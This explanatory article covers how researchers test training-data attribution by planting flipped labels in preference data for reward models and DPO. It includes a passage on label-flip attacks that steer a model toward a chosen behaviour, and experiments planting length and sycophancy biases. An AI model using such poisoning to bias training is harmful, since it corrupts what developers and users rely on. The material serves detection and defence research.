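# Testing training-data attribution with planted errors in preference labels

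## How preference labels train a model, and how attribution is tested

Training-data attribution traces a machine-learning model's behaviour back to the training examples that produced it. Given a trained model and a behaviour of interest, such as a wrong answer, an attribution method assigns each training example an attribution score, which estimates how much that example contributed to the behaviour. Researchers use the scores to explain individual predictions and to find mislabelled or poisoned data.

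Attribution scores are hard to check because nobody knows in advance which of many thousands of examples made a model behave as it does, and retraining the model without each example in turn would take too much computation. Experimenters can get around this by supplying the cause themselves. They change some labels on purpose and record which ones. These changed labels are called planted errors. The experimenters then train a model on the altered data and see whether the attribution method ranks the changed examples near the top.

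Preference labels, which show language models what kind of answer people like, are an obvious place to test attribution with planted errors. Min, Lee and colleagues note in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) that human feedback is often noisy or biased, especially when the responses are complex. A developer who finds a model confidently wrong would therefore want to know whether bad labels caused the error.

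### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking which response a labeller preferred. The preferred response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". A reward model learns from such pairs to score any response. It is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. The margin of a pair is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score.

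The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects margins to labels. It sets the probability that a labeller prefers the chosen response at $\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. A margin of 0 means even odds, a margin of 1 means 73% and a margin of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the reward model $r_\theta$ so that the recorded labels become probable, which amounts to minimising the following loss over all pairs, with $x$ for the prompt and $y_c$, $y_r$ for the chosen and rejected responses:

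$$\ell = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)$$

The loss is 0.05 at a margin of 3, 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 3.05 at a margin of −3. The size of its slope at margin $m$ is $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.95 at a margin of −3. A pair that the model orders against its label by 3 points therefore has about twenty times as strong an effect on the margin as a pair that it orders as labelled by 3 points. The formula is the same whether or not the label is right, so a reversed label pushes the margin in the wrong direction, and does so most strongly where the rest of the data supports the opposite order.

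Preference probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that adding the same amount to all of these scores leaves every preference probability unchanged. A large margin between two scores is therefore a sign of confidence, regardless of how high the scores are.

Once the reward model is ready, developers usually fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with (the reference model). Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed in order to skip this stage. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward function, the language model that best satisfies the reinforcement-learning objective has a known form,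 and inverting that form expresses the reward through the language model's own probabilities $\pi_\theta$ and those of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. One awkward term remains, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. The margin becomes

$$m = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

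where the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty ties the model to its starting point. Developers then minimise the same loss, $-\log \sigma(m)$, on the language model directly. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 1 means that training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A reversed label under DPO acts on the language model itself and makes the worse response more likely relative to the better one. There is no separate reward model in which to look for the damage.

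### Where a confident preference comes from

Suppose a reward model scores a long, mistaken answer 3 points above a short, correct one. Such a strong preference for the worse response is a confident error. In general, a large margin can have one of three causes. Sound labels on similar pairs may support it. Wrong labels may have produced it, for instance if labellers skimmed the answers and rewarded length. Or the model may be extrapolating, meaning that it is scoring a case its preference labels do not cover.

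If wrong labels caused the error, correcting them and retraining should remove it. If the model is extrapolating, there may be no label to correct, and the developer needs new pairs that cover the case. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty in the reinforcement-learning stage exists partly to limit extrapolation, by keeping the language model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

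Attribution scores alone do not separate these origins. The method scores every training pair, so some pair will rank first whatever the origin of the margin. That pair could be the cause, or it could merely be the pair most similar to a case the labels never covered. Planted errors allow a test of only one kind of case, where the experimenters know that wrong labels exist and which ones they are.

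### The influence function

Many attribution scores descend from the influence function, a tool from robust statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning. The underlying question is how the model would differ without a given training example. Since retraining for every example is too slow, they considered a tiny change of weight instead. Let example $z_i$ count slightly more in the training loss, work out how the parameters shift in response, and then work out how that shift changes some quantity $F$. This quantity is the target behaviour, the thing whose cause is sought. The result is

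$$I_F(z_i) = -\,\nabla_\theta F(\hat\theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i, \hat\theta)$$

where $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained parameters. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell(z_i, \hat\theta)$ measures how the loss on the training example changes with each parameter. Giving the example more weight moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which is why there is a minus sign. The change is small if the model already fits the example well.

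$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Its inverse converts the push into a movement of the parameters. Koh and Liang describe this factor as the "resistance" of the other training points. The same push moves the parameters much further in directions that few examples constrain than in directions that many constrain, where the loss curves steeply.

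Finally, the gradient $\nabla_\theta F(\hat\theta)$ translates the movement of the parameters into a change in the target behaviour.

Min and colleagues use the total loss on a small validation set of pairs with trusted labels as their target. A training pair with a positive score is harmful, because giving it more weight would raise the validation loss, and a pair with a negative score is helpful. The target could also be the margin on a single pair, and the choice of target can change the ranking considerably. Multiplying an example's score by $-1/n$ estimates the effect of removing it from a set of $n$ examples.

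The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of a smooth, convex loss, which is true of logistic regression but not of language models. Koh and Liang checked their estimates by removing examples and retraining. The predicted and actual changes matched closely for logistic regression on handwritten digits. For a small convolutional network that had not converged, the correlation was still 0.86 across the 100 most influential examples. Park, Georgiev and colleagues tested larger image and text classifiers in *TRAK* (2023) and found that influence-function estimates were markedly worse than the best available methods at predicting how the classifiers change when part of the training data is removed.

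### A worked example

As an example, we use a reward model with only two inputs, the quality of a response and its length, with weights of 1.0 and 0.5. The margin $m$ of a pair depends only on $d$, the inputs of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and the gradient of the loss is $-\sigma(-m)\,d$. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the Hessian is the identity matrix, so both weights are equally easy to move.

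| Pair | Chosen minus rejected (quality, length) | Margin | σ(−margin) | Gradient of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pair with a flipped label | (−1, +2) | 0 | 0.50 | (0.50, −1.00) |
| Training pair with a correct label | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.27 | (−0.27, 0) |
| Validation pair | (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.38 | (−0.38, 0.38) |

In the flipped pair, the response marked as chosen is one unit worse and two units longer than the other. The influence score is the negative dot product of the validation and training gradients. For the flipped pair, the score is −[(−0.38)(0.50) + (0.38)(−1.00)], or about +0.57, so the pair is harmful. For the correct pair, it is −[(−0.38)(−0.27) + (0.38)(0)], or about −0.10, so the pair is mildly helpful.

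The signs make sense because more weight on the flipped pair lowers the model's weight on quality and raises its weight on length. Both changes count against the better response in the validation pair, which is the shorter one. Length accounts for two thirds of the flipped pair's score. If this pair had been labeled correctly, its difference would be (1, −2), its margin would still be 0, and its score would be −0.57, so the label alone determines whether the pair harms or helps. The correct pair scores low partly because the model already ranks it correctly and partly because it carries no information about length.

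The score also depends on the Hessian. If other pairs in the dataset constrained the length weight four times as strongly, the curvature in that direction would be 4. The length part of the flipped pair's score would shrink to a quarter of its size, and the total would fall from 0.57 to 0.28, even though the pair itself would be unchanged.

### Cheaper estimators

A Hessian for a model with billions of parameters is too large to compute, let alone invert. Several cheaper scores are in common use.

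Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly, as in the worked example. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which makes this comparison at several saved checkpoints of the training run and adds up the results, weighted by the learning rate. TracIn reverses the sign convention above, so a positive score marks an example that lowers the loss on the target.

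TRAK, Park and colleagues' method, treats the network as if it were linear around its trained parameters, compresses the gradients by random projection, and averages the estimates over several models. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses these approximations mathematically, mainly for models with fewer parameters than training examples. It finds that TRAK can get the exact order of examples badly wrong and still separate highly influential examples from weakly influential ones. This separation matters more than the exact order for finding planted errors.

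LESS, by Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), is a method for choosing fine-tuning data. It compares the gradient on the target with the update that Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, would make on the training example, again after random projection. Short responses tend to have larger gradients, and a plain dot product would favour them, so LESS uses cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the gradients. Favouring short responses could matter a good deal when the suspected error is about length.

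Activation similarity compares the network's internal activations on the two inputs, without using gradients. Its simplest form ignores the label, so it gives the same result for a pair and its flipped copy. Another version subtracts the rejected response's activations from the chosen response's, so flipping the label reverses the sign of the difference.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that these methods often disagree because they estimate different things. Gradient similarity approximates the effect of one more training step on an example, and TracIn sums such effects over a training run. The influence function approximates how the model would change if the example's weight in the training loss were altered slightly and the model were trained to convergence again. Two rankings can therefore differ without either being wrong, which makes an external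 check more useful.

### The planted-error test

The test comes from the same paper by Koh and Liang. They took 4,147 training emails from a public spam dataset, reversed the labels on a random 10%, and trained a logistic regression on word counts. They then simulated a person inspecting the emails one at a time and correcting any reversed labels. The emails were ranked by self-influence, the influence of an email on its own loss, which is large for emails whose labels conflict with the rest of the data. Over 40 repetitions, this ordering found the reversed labels and restored accuracy with less checking than inspecting emails at random or starting with those of highest loss.

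This older work concerned ordinary classification, where each email has its own label and no one compares two responses. Self-influence also finds examples that are unlike the rest of the data, which is different from finding the cause of a particular mistake.

In another experiment, Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 24 young children from the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, leaving four, three of whom had returned to hospital soon after discharge. The model trained on the remaining records made wrong predictions for many children in the test data. For one of these errors, each of the four children in the training set was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. All four labels were correct, and the error came from the removal of the other children, so a high attribution score doesn't prove that a label is wrong.

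Applied to preference data, the full test runs as follows.

1. The experimenters corrupt some labels. They may reverse labels on pairs picked by chance (random flips) or on pairs picked by a rule such as "the longer response wins" (systematic flips). A rule gives the model a pattern to learn, which chance does not.
2. They record which pairs they changed and withhold the record from the attribution method.
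3. They train a model on the corrupted data.
4. They confirm that the model learned the error, preferably by comparison with a model trained on the original labels.
5. They choose a target behaviour and compute an attribution score for every training pair.
6. They compare the resulting ranking with the record.
7. They remove or correct the pairs at the top of the ranking, train again and measure whether the behaviour changes. This is the retraining check.

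A poor ranking is hard to interpret without confirmation that the model learned the error, because the method may have missed labels that had no effect. Garima and colleagues had clear evidence that their planted labels harmed an image classifier. They gave 10% of the training images a plausible wrong label. The network fit 99.6% of its training labels, including many of the wrong ones, and its accuracy on test images fell from 93.4% to 87.0%.

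A method can recover planted labels because they look unusual, whether or not they produced the behaviour in question. Retraining without the pairs the method flags shows whether they did, provided that the experimenters also retrain with an equal number of pairs removed at random and compare the results. This control is needed because removing data can itself make a model worse. In an image experiment by Li and colleagues with 20% wrong labels, removing a random tenth of the training set lowered accuracy.

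Park and colleagues regard detecting mislabelled data as a useful proxy, but one whose results may depend too heavily on the details of the task. They prefer to train models on many random subsets of the data and measure how well the attribution scores predict the differences in output. In their experiments, they used 100 subsets, each half the size of the full training set, and trained five models on each. This procedure requires no planted errors, but 500 training runs are impractical for most large language models.

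### Measuring a ranking against the record

The most common summary of the comparison is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of corrupted examples that a method flags against the share of uncorrupted examples it flags, as the threshold for flagging loosens. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen corrupted example ranks above a randomly chosen uncorrupted one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

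Precision is the share of flagged examples that are corrupted. It has to be compared with the base rate, the share of corrupted examples in the whole dataset, because flagging at random gives a precision equal to the base rate. Suppose experimenters flip 500 labels out of 10,000, a base rate of 5%, and a method flags 60% of the flipped pairs and 20% of the unflipped ones. That is 300 flipped pairs and 1,900 unflipped ones, so precision is about 14%. This is nearly three times the base rate, but a person checking the flagged pairs would still find about six unflipped pairs for every flipped one. If half the labels were flipped, the same rates would give a precision of 75%.

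AUROC does not depend on the base rate, but it averages over the whole ranking and can hide how accurate the top is. In the image experiment by Li and colleagues, one version of TracIn had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, but 81% of the images in the top 1% of its ranking had wrong labels, against a base rate of 20%. Both figures can be true only if many of the other mislabelled images ranked unusually low. The ranking was excellent for a developer with time to check only 450 of the 45,000 training images, but close to useless for finding all of the roughly 9,000 wrong labels.

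## Random label flips and their effect on a model's confidence

Random flips are the simplest errors to plant because the experimenters need no theory of how real labellers go wrong. But random flips predictably make a reward model less confident, so they don't reproduce the problem a developer sees when a model is confidently wrong.

### How flips change a preference probability

Suppose labellers prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and the experimenters then reverse each label with probability $\rho$. A can end up marked as chosen in two ways. Either a labeller preferred A and the label survived, or a labeller preferred B and the experimenters reversed the label. The probability that the data show A as chosen is therefore

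$$p' = p(1-\rho) + (1-p)\rho = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\rho)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Randomly flipping a fraction $\rho$ of the labels moves the probability that A is labelled as preferred toward one half, shrinking its distance from one half by a factor of $1-2\rho$. At $\rho = 0.2$ the factor is 0.6, so a true probability of 0.95 becomes 0.77. A model that learns this probability gives the pair a margin of 1.2 in log-odds instead of 2.9. Even if every labeller preferred A, the probability after flipping would be only 0.8, which caps the margin at 1.4. The model becomes less confident about every pair, but it still ranks the same response higher as long as $\rho$ is below one half.

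In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use the same formula but let the flip rate vary from pair to pair. They call such flips instance-dependent and argue that real annotation errors depend on the content being annotated. The preference reverses for any pair whose flip rate exceeds one half. If a rule flips 90% of the labels on one kind of pair, a true preference probability of 0.95 becomes 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.14. A model that learns this confidently prefers the worse response, giving it an 86% chance of winning.

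A rule that targets one kind of preference pair can reverse most of that kind's labels with few flips overall. If that kind makes up 2% of the dataset, reversing 90% of its labels changes 1.8% of all labels. The same number of flips scattered at random would lower a model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.93.

Random label flips make a model less sure of the right answers, so a test that uses them does not test the attribution of confident errors. An attribution method could rank every flipped pair at the top without tracing a strong preference for a worse response. The exception is that a large model can memorise individual flipped pairs and become confidently wrong about them, but these errors need not spread to new prompts.

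### Evidence from reward models and DPO

The formula describes what a model would learn from unlimited data. To test what happens in practice, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public preference datasets and flipped a growing share of the labels at random. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scores higher, changed little until 30–40% of the labels were wrong, but the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. Shen and colleagues conclude that the flips made the models uncertain but did not reverse their predictions.

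They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often its predictions are correct. On UltraFeedback, a public dataset with labels based on GPT-4 ratings, the error fell from 0.183 without flips to 0.086 with 30% flips. This is probably because the original models were overconfident, and the flips pulled the predicted probabilities towards 0.5, closer to the models' real accuracy.

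With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. These percentages make the models look more robust than they were, because guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. A model with a peak accuracy of 65% that kept 78.9% of it would score 51%. With limited data, random flips can shrink a margin so far that its sign depends on chance.

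Random flips can also harm a language model without lowering its accuracy on test pairs much. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) used DPO to fine-tune a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. After two epochs (passes through the data), accuracy on correctly labelled test pairs was 66.7% without flips and 65.3% with 30% of training labels flipped. The quality of the model's writing fell much further. When a separate reward model scored the answers, the model trained on flipped labels beat the one trained on the original labels only 34.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their answers were equally good.

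One explanation, which Luo and colleagues do not offer, is that random flips work like shorter training. Early in DPO all margins are near 0, so each flipped pair roughly cancels a correct one and the net push on the model shrinks by the same factor of $1-2\rho$. Two epochs with 30% flips would then amount to 0.8 epochs with the original labels. The reported win rates fit this hypothesis well:

| Flipped labels | Epochs | Epochs × (1 − 2ρ) | Win rate |
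|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 | 0.8 | 34.5% |
| 10% | 1 | 0.8 | 33.6% |
| None | 1 | 1.0 | 37.8% |
| 20% | 2 | 1.2 | 41.7% |
| 10% | 2 | 1.6 | 45.9% |
| None | 2 | 2.0 | 50.0% |

Instance-dependent flips affect accuracy differently. Xu and colleagues scored each pair with a formula based on features such as the length of the two responses and flipped every pair whose score passed a threshold. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model with DPO. Its accuracy on UltraFeedback fell from 68.2% without flips to 55.4% with 30% of pairs flipped and 51.9% with 40% flipped. On HH_Golden, a dataset in which the chosen responses are much better than the rejected ones, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 58.6% with 40% flipped.

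These figures are close to those expected if the model had reversed its preferences on exactly the affected pairs. If 40% of the HH_Golden test pairs meet the flipping rule, and the model's accuracy on them fell from 98.9% to 1.1%, overall accuracy would be 0.6 × 98.9% + 0.4 × 1.1%, or about 60%. The same calculation gives 54% for UltraFeedback. Random flips at these rates would have left most preferences weaker but still correct.

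Flips that depend on content do not always reverse a model's preferences. In a simulation by Luo and colleagues, their effect depended on the data as well as on the rule for flipping labels. The researchers used a linear reward model with known true weights and measured the angle between the true and learned weights. They flipped labels based on a feature unrelated to the true preference. When the features had a symmetric, bell-shaped distribution, DPO still learned the right direction on average, as it did with random flips. When the distribution was skewed, the angle grew from 16 degrees with 10% of labels flipped to 58 degrees with 40% flipped, compared with 9 degrees for a model trained on correct labels.

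A very small number of bad examples can change a reward model's preferences. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed every pair containing a list or bold text from a subset of UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. On 200 test pairs in which the two responses differed only in whether they used a list, the model preferred the version with the list 51% of the time. When they added pairs that marked the list version as better, this rose to 71.5% with 0.14% of the data and 77.5% with 0.7%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%.

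The added pairs probably had such a strong effect because the remaining data contained no lists or bold text, so no other pairs counteracted them. Zhang and colleagues added new pairs rather than flipping existing labels. Their win rates measure how often the model prefers a list, not how strongly, so they establish a bias but not a large margin. Randomly flipping 0.7% of the labels would lower a preference probability of 0.95 to 0.94.

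### Why a fitted pair is hard to find

Each pair's gradient is scaled by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin in favour of the recorded label. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 but only 0.018 at a margin of 4, so a pair has little effect on the parameters once the model has fitted it.

The table applies this to the two cases above, in which labellers originally preferred the better response with probability 0.95. It assumes the model has learned the altered probabilities and has not memorised individual pairs.

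| | 20% of labels flipped at random | 90% of labels flipped by a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Learned probability that the better response wins | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| σ(−m) for a flipped pair | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| σ(−m) for a correctly labelled pair | 0.23 | 0.86 |

Randomly flipped pairs contradict what the model has learned, so their gradients are about three times as large as those of correct pairs. They also have a higher loss, so ranking pairs by loss would find many of them. But where a rule has flipped 90% of the labels, the flipped pairs agree with the model, and the few remaining correct labels have gradients six times as large. Someone who inspected the pairs with the highest loss would find the correct labels first and might reverse them.

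An attribution score can still separate flipped pairs from correct ones if its target is a pair with a trusted label, because flipped pairs harm that target and correct ones help it. But the score of each flipped pair remains small, and thousands of other pairs happen to harm the same target slightly, which makes the flipped pairs hard to pick out.

Memorisation causes the same difficulty even for random flips. At a margin of 4, the loss on a pair is 0.018, so a memorised flip looks like one of the cleanest pairs in the dataset. The flipped pair in the previous section's linear example had a margin of 0 and an influence score of 0.57. With a margin of 4 and everything else unchanged, its score would be 0.02.

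The difficulty is greatest for scores computed only at the final checkpoint. Suppose a flipped pair has margins of −1, 0, 2 and 4 at four checkpoints, while a correctly labelled pair has margins of 1, 2, 3 and 4. At the last checkpoint, the factor is 0.018 for both. The sum of the factor over all four checkpoints is 1.37 for the flipped pair and 0.45 for the correct one. TracIn, which sums over checkpoints, can detect this difference if the developers saved checkpoints early enough in training.

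Cosine similarity, which LESS uses, also avoids the problem because it ignores the length of a pair's gradient, which is all that the factor changes. But the score then no longer reflects how strongly training on the pair would still change the model.

In theory, the influence function compensates for a fitted pair's small gradient. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) derives the gradient and curvature of the DPO loss for a simplified, log-linear language model. A fitted pair contributes little to either. If no other pair constrains the same direction, the inverse Hessian is large in that direction and magnifies the small gradient. In practice, estimators for large models usually add a constant to the Hessian to make it invertible, and this constant can outweigh the small curvature on which the compensation depends.

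Yang and colleagues also restate that, in the log-linear model, swapping a pair's label changes its gradient by the same vector at any margin. Deleting the pair removes only its remaining gradient, which at a margin of 4 is 1.8% of that vector. At that margin, correcting the label therefore gives an initial push more than fifty times as strong as deleting the pair. This matters for retraining checks because a score that estimates the effect of deletion could be close to zero for a pair whose correction would change the model considerably.

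### Two methods for detecting flips during DPO

Two papers from 2026 examine whether a language model can identify flipped labels during DPO training. Both methods compare each label with the model's own margin and treat a strong contradiction as a sign of a flip. Neither method computes attribution scores.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, standardise each margin against a running average and turn it into three weights, for a correct label, a flipped label and a tie. The training loss then mixes the ordinary DPO loss, the loss with the label reversed, and a loss that discourages a strong preference in either direction. With 20% of the labels flipped, ranking pairs by flip weight gave an AUROC of 0.731. The average flip weight was 0.473 for flipped pairs and 0.197 for the others.

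Cho and colleagues then looked for errors they had not planted. On 8,000 held-out pairs with unmodified labels, the flip weight predicted where an independent reward model disagreed with the label, with an AUROC of 0.779. The reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels, but a disagreement does not prove that the label is wrong, since the reward model also makes errors. The task may also have been easier because the language model had never trained on the held-out pairs and so could not have fit their labels. Cho and colleagues warn against treating the weights as an audit of the dataset.

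Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a reliability weight. The weight stays at 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label, and it can fall to 0, which reverses the label. For comparison, they trained models with PLC-DPO on the same randomly flipped data. They measured how much weight each method placed on the reversed label, then divided the average for flipped pairs by the average for unflipped pairs. A ratio of 1 means the method treats both groups alike.

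| Flipped labels | Ratio, PLC-DPO | Ratio, RW-DPO | Flipped pairs flagged by RW-DPO | Precision of RW-DPO's flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | 3.21 | 31% | 24% |
| 20% | 1.00 | 2.99 | 31% | 40% |
| 30% | 1.02 | 2.41 | 30% | 50% |

PLC-DPO spread its correction evenly over flipped and unflipped pairs, which is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.731. RW-DPO did better but still missed about 70% of the flips.

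The two papers measured PLC-DPO at different points in training. Cho and colleagues describe their AUROC as "cumulative", which suggests that it pools weights from the whole run. Their standard run lasts one epoch, so the model computes each margin before it has trained on that pair. Luo and colleagues' training code had not stored the weights, so they recomputed them from the final model, after two epochs of training on every pair. If the model had fitted many of the flipped labels by then, its margins would no longer conflict with those labels, and the correction would look evenly spread.

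This explanation is a hypothesis, since neither paper tests it. The simulations by Luo and colleagues offer some support. Their linear models had at most 50 inputs for at least 2,000 pairs in total, so they could not memorise individual labels. Luo and colleagues again applied PLC-DPO's formula to the final model, and it flagged 99% of the flipped pairs and 15% of the correct ones. Measuring at the end therefore did not hide the flips in these models, which were too small to memorise them. However, the simulated flips were easier to detect because this experiment reversed only clear-cut preferences.

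The precision of RW-DPO's flags rose from 17–42% in one-epoch runs to 24–50% in two-epoch runs, although the model had by then already seen every pair once. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but the two-epoch runs also used a stricter threshold for flagging, which tends to raise precision by itself.

Timing also affects the comparison. The RW-DPO weights come from the second epoch, when the model had trained on each pair only once, while the PLC-DPO weights come from the end of training. The choice of metric probably matters less, because Cho and colleagues' averages, 0.473 and 0.197, give a ratio of 2.4, far from the 1.00 that Luo and colleagues found at the same flip rate. Differences in model, dataset size and training length could also explain the gap. Storing the weights at every step of one run and comparing them with those of the final model would show how much timing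 matters.

Timing cannot explain everything, because a second set of cumulative results in the PLC-DPO paper is much worse. Cho and colleagues corrupted pairs they call hard and ranked them by the same flip weight. With 5% corruption the AUROC was 0.293, so flipped pairs usually looked less suspicious than unflipped ones. With 20% it was 0.493, no better than guessing. Cho and colleagues do not explain the gap. If the model already contradicted the original labels of the hard pairs, swapping those labels would have made them agree with the model. That would explain an AUROC below 0.5, but not its rise to 0.592 with 30% corruption.

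No method can find every flip from a single label per pair, because when a preference is close, a surprising label may be the labeller's honest choice. Luo and colleagues prove that if the true margin $d$ is known and a label is equally likely to be flipped or correct, the lowest possible error rate is $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 27% at a margin of 1 and 1.8% at a margin of 4. Recovering every flip in a dataset of $n$ pairs would require margins of around $\log n$, or about 10 for 20,000 pairs.

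### Finding wrong labels and explaining a behaviour

The comparison by Luo and colleagues also shows that a method can improve a model without finding the wrong labels. Averaged over the three flip rates, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO had almost identical win rates, 54.0% and 54.1%, against a model trained by DPO on the original labels, although only RW-DPO concentrated its correction on the flipped pairs. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO with no planted flips, so at least part of their advantage did not come from correcting planted errors.

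Some methods protect a model without looking for wrong labels. Yang and colleagues consider an attacker who flips selected labels to steer a model towards a chosen behaviour. Their defence removes the pairs whose flipping could have the largest effect on the gradient. It can compute this effect before training from the difference between the two responses, whichever one the label favours. The defence needs an upper limit on the number of flips. Because it does not check which labels were flipped, it removes some correct ones to protect against the most damaging wrong ones.

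Explaining a particular behaviour is a separate task from detecting wrong labels or protecting the model from them. In a dataset of 20,000 pairs with 20% random flips, a perfect detector would list all 4,000 wrong labels, but the list would not show which of them, if any, made the model prefer a worse answer to one particular prompt. The flip weights and reliability weights cannot show this either, because their calculations do not include a target behaviour, whereas the calculation of an influence score does.

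In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) used influence scores to find wrong labels in an easier setting. They relabelled 20% of the nines as fours in a set of handwritten fours and nines from the MNIST dataset, then trained a small image classifier on the result. They scored each training image by its average influence on the test images that the classifier got wrong. A threshold on this score flagged almost 90% of the flipped images and only 0.40% of the others. About 1,190 of the 11,791 training images were flipped, so about 96% of the flagged images had flipped labels.

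Several features of the experiment made detection easier than it would be with preference labels. A handwritten digit usually has one correct class, whereas in many pairs of responses neither is clearly better. The flips all went in one direction, and the experimenters knew which test images the classifier had got wrong. They had also compared several network designs and picked the one that the flipped labels harmed most clearly. This was reasonable for a first test, but it means the detection rate may not hold for other networks.

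Jørgensen and colleagues also used chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. They changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion (a build-up of fluid around the lungs) to negative and trained a much larger network. To keep the computation manageable, they calculated the Hessian for its last layer only. Images with flipped labels again tended to have higher influence scores than the rest.

Another of their examples, with a classifier trained on the original MNIST labels, shows that the training images that explain a mistake may be correctly labelled. The classifier mistook a four for a two. Of the ten training images with the most influence on this mistake, six were harmful. All six were correctly labelled twos that were harmful because they looked like the four. Relabelling them as fours would have introduced six new errors.

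## Length and sycophancy errors planted in Anthropic's helpfulness data

Min and colleagues ran the planted-error test on a reward model, using errors that follow a rule. Their data came from Anthropic-HH, Anthropic's public dataset, in which labellers read two replies from an AI assistant and chose the more helpful one. The researchers reversed labels to favour the longer reply in one experiment and the more sycophantic reply, meaning the one that agreed with or flattered the user more, in another. Real labellers may well make both mistakes, so these flips are more realistic than random ones.

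### Planting the errors

Each training set had 15,000 pairs. For the length experiment, Min and colleagues took a fifth of the pairs (3,000) and swapped the label wherever the labellers had chosen the shorter reply. This flipped 984 labels, 6.56% of the training set.

The rule covered only a fifth of the pairs, so it could weaken the preference for good short answers but not reverse it. If labellers preferred a short, correct answer to a long, mistaken one with probability 0.95, the rule would lower that to 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, about as low as with 20% random flips. Unlike random flips, these all favour longer replies, but at this rate they should not produce a confident error by themselves.

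To plant the sycophancy errors, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro rate each reply's sycophancy from 1 to 5, then averaged the two models' ratings. They swapped the label if the labellers had chosen the less sycophantic reply and the replies' average ratings differed by less than 1.5 points. This changed 4.17% of the labels, or about 625 pairs. Pairs with a wider gap kept their labels, so the clearest examples of labellers preferring a less sycophantic reply stayed in the data and worked against the planted bias.

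The language models' sycophancy ratings were noisy. When two researchers rated 100 replies by hand, their scores correlated at 0.62 with each other and at 0.56 with the models' scores. Some of the planted errors therefore probably favoured replies that a person would not call sycophantic.

### Computing the influence scores

The reward model was Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta, with an added output layer. Min and colleagues trained it for four epochs with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added parameters, here about 42 million. The Hessian of even this smaller set is far too large to invert. They used an approximation called DataInf, which one of them, Yongchan Kwon, had developed with other colleagues:

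$$H^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(I - \frac{v_j v_j^\top}{\lambda + v_j^\top v_j}\right)$$

Here $v_j$ is the gradient of the loss on training pair $j$ and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. DataInf treats the Hessian as an average of simple matrices, one for each pair. Each matrix has an inverse that is easy to write down, and DataInf averages these inverses to approximate the inverse of the Hessian. The influence score then requires only dot products between gradients. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation error may grow with model size, and that exact scores are infeasible to compute for comparison.

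The formula suggests that DataInf often stays close to plain gradient similarity. Averaged over all pairs, the fractions in the sum form a matrix whose eigenvalues add up to less than 1. Subtracting this matrix can therefore remove more than half of a gradient's effect in at most one direction. If the computation runs layer by layer, the same limit applies within each layer. Unless a few directions dominate the gradients, the ranking should resemble a ranking by dot products. The experiments did not include gradient similarity as a baseline, so they cannot show whether the approximate Hessian helped.

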